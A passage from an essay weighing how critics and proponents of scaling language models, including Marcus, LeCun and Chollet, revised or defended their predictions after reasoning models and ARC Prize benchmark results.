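Sanfilippo's accusation is partly unfair to Marcus and Kambhampati's group, because both had allowed for what happened. Marcus had said that scaling would not be enough and that the field would need other techniques. Kambhampati's group had expected externally verified plans to make good training data, which is close to how developers later trained reasoning models.

The criticism is fairer when applied to LeCun, whose slides made no exception for models that learn to correct themselves. Reasoning models succeeded with long autoregressive answers and more of the reinforcement learning he had wanted to avoid. But he still calls them language models, rather than renaming them to avoid the criticism, and still says they won't reach human-level intelligence.

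Chollet is harder to judge. He had proposed program search as a remedy in 2019, so he could say that o3 had followed his advice. But he classified chain of thought as program search only after seeing o3's score, and he was guessing about how o3 worked. A critic can't be proven wrong if he classifies systems by whether they succeed. In his favor, he announced the change immediately and told others to revise their views too.

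ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target", and each new benchmark measures what the latest models still can't do. That is a sensible way to design tests, but it means there will usually be one that AI fails. Chollet set an end point in December 2024, when he said that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. After Astra's success, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Ordinary people don't find those easy, so if the next benchmark tests them, failing it would not show that AI falls short by Chollet's standard.

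Proponents revised their claims as well. In early 2025, Marcus said that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had all come to believe that scaling has limits. Marcus is not a neutral source, but Sutskever did say publicly, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because the supply of text was not growing as fast as computing power.

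Others broadened the meaning of "scaling". Before o1, it usually meant larger models, more text and more computation in pretraining. It now also includes reinforcement learning and longer answers, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls test-time compute a second scaling paradigm. Under this broader meaning, almost any improvement that uses more computation counts as a success for scaling, just as almost any system with an answer checker can count as neurosymbolic.

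Sanfilippo's own position is more specific than that, and researchers can test it. If pretraining already supplies what a model needs for reasoning, a base model given enough attempts should solve most of the problems its reasoning version solves. Yue and colleagues' results mostly support him, but in the DELTA experiment a small model learned to solve a kind of puzzle it had failed thousands of times. Sanfilippo also wrote that everyone who had called language models a dead end "was just wrong", without separating those who objected to next-token prediction from those who objected to relying on pretraining alone. R1 is good evidence against the first group, but the second can point out that DeepSeek had to add reinforcement learning to get it.
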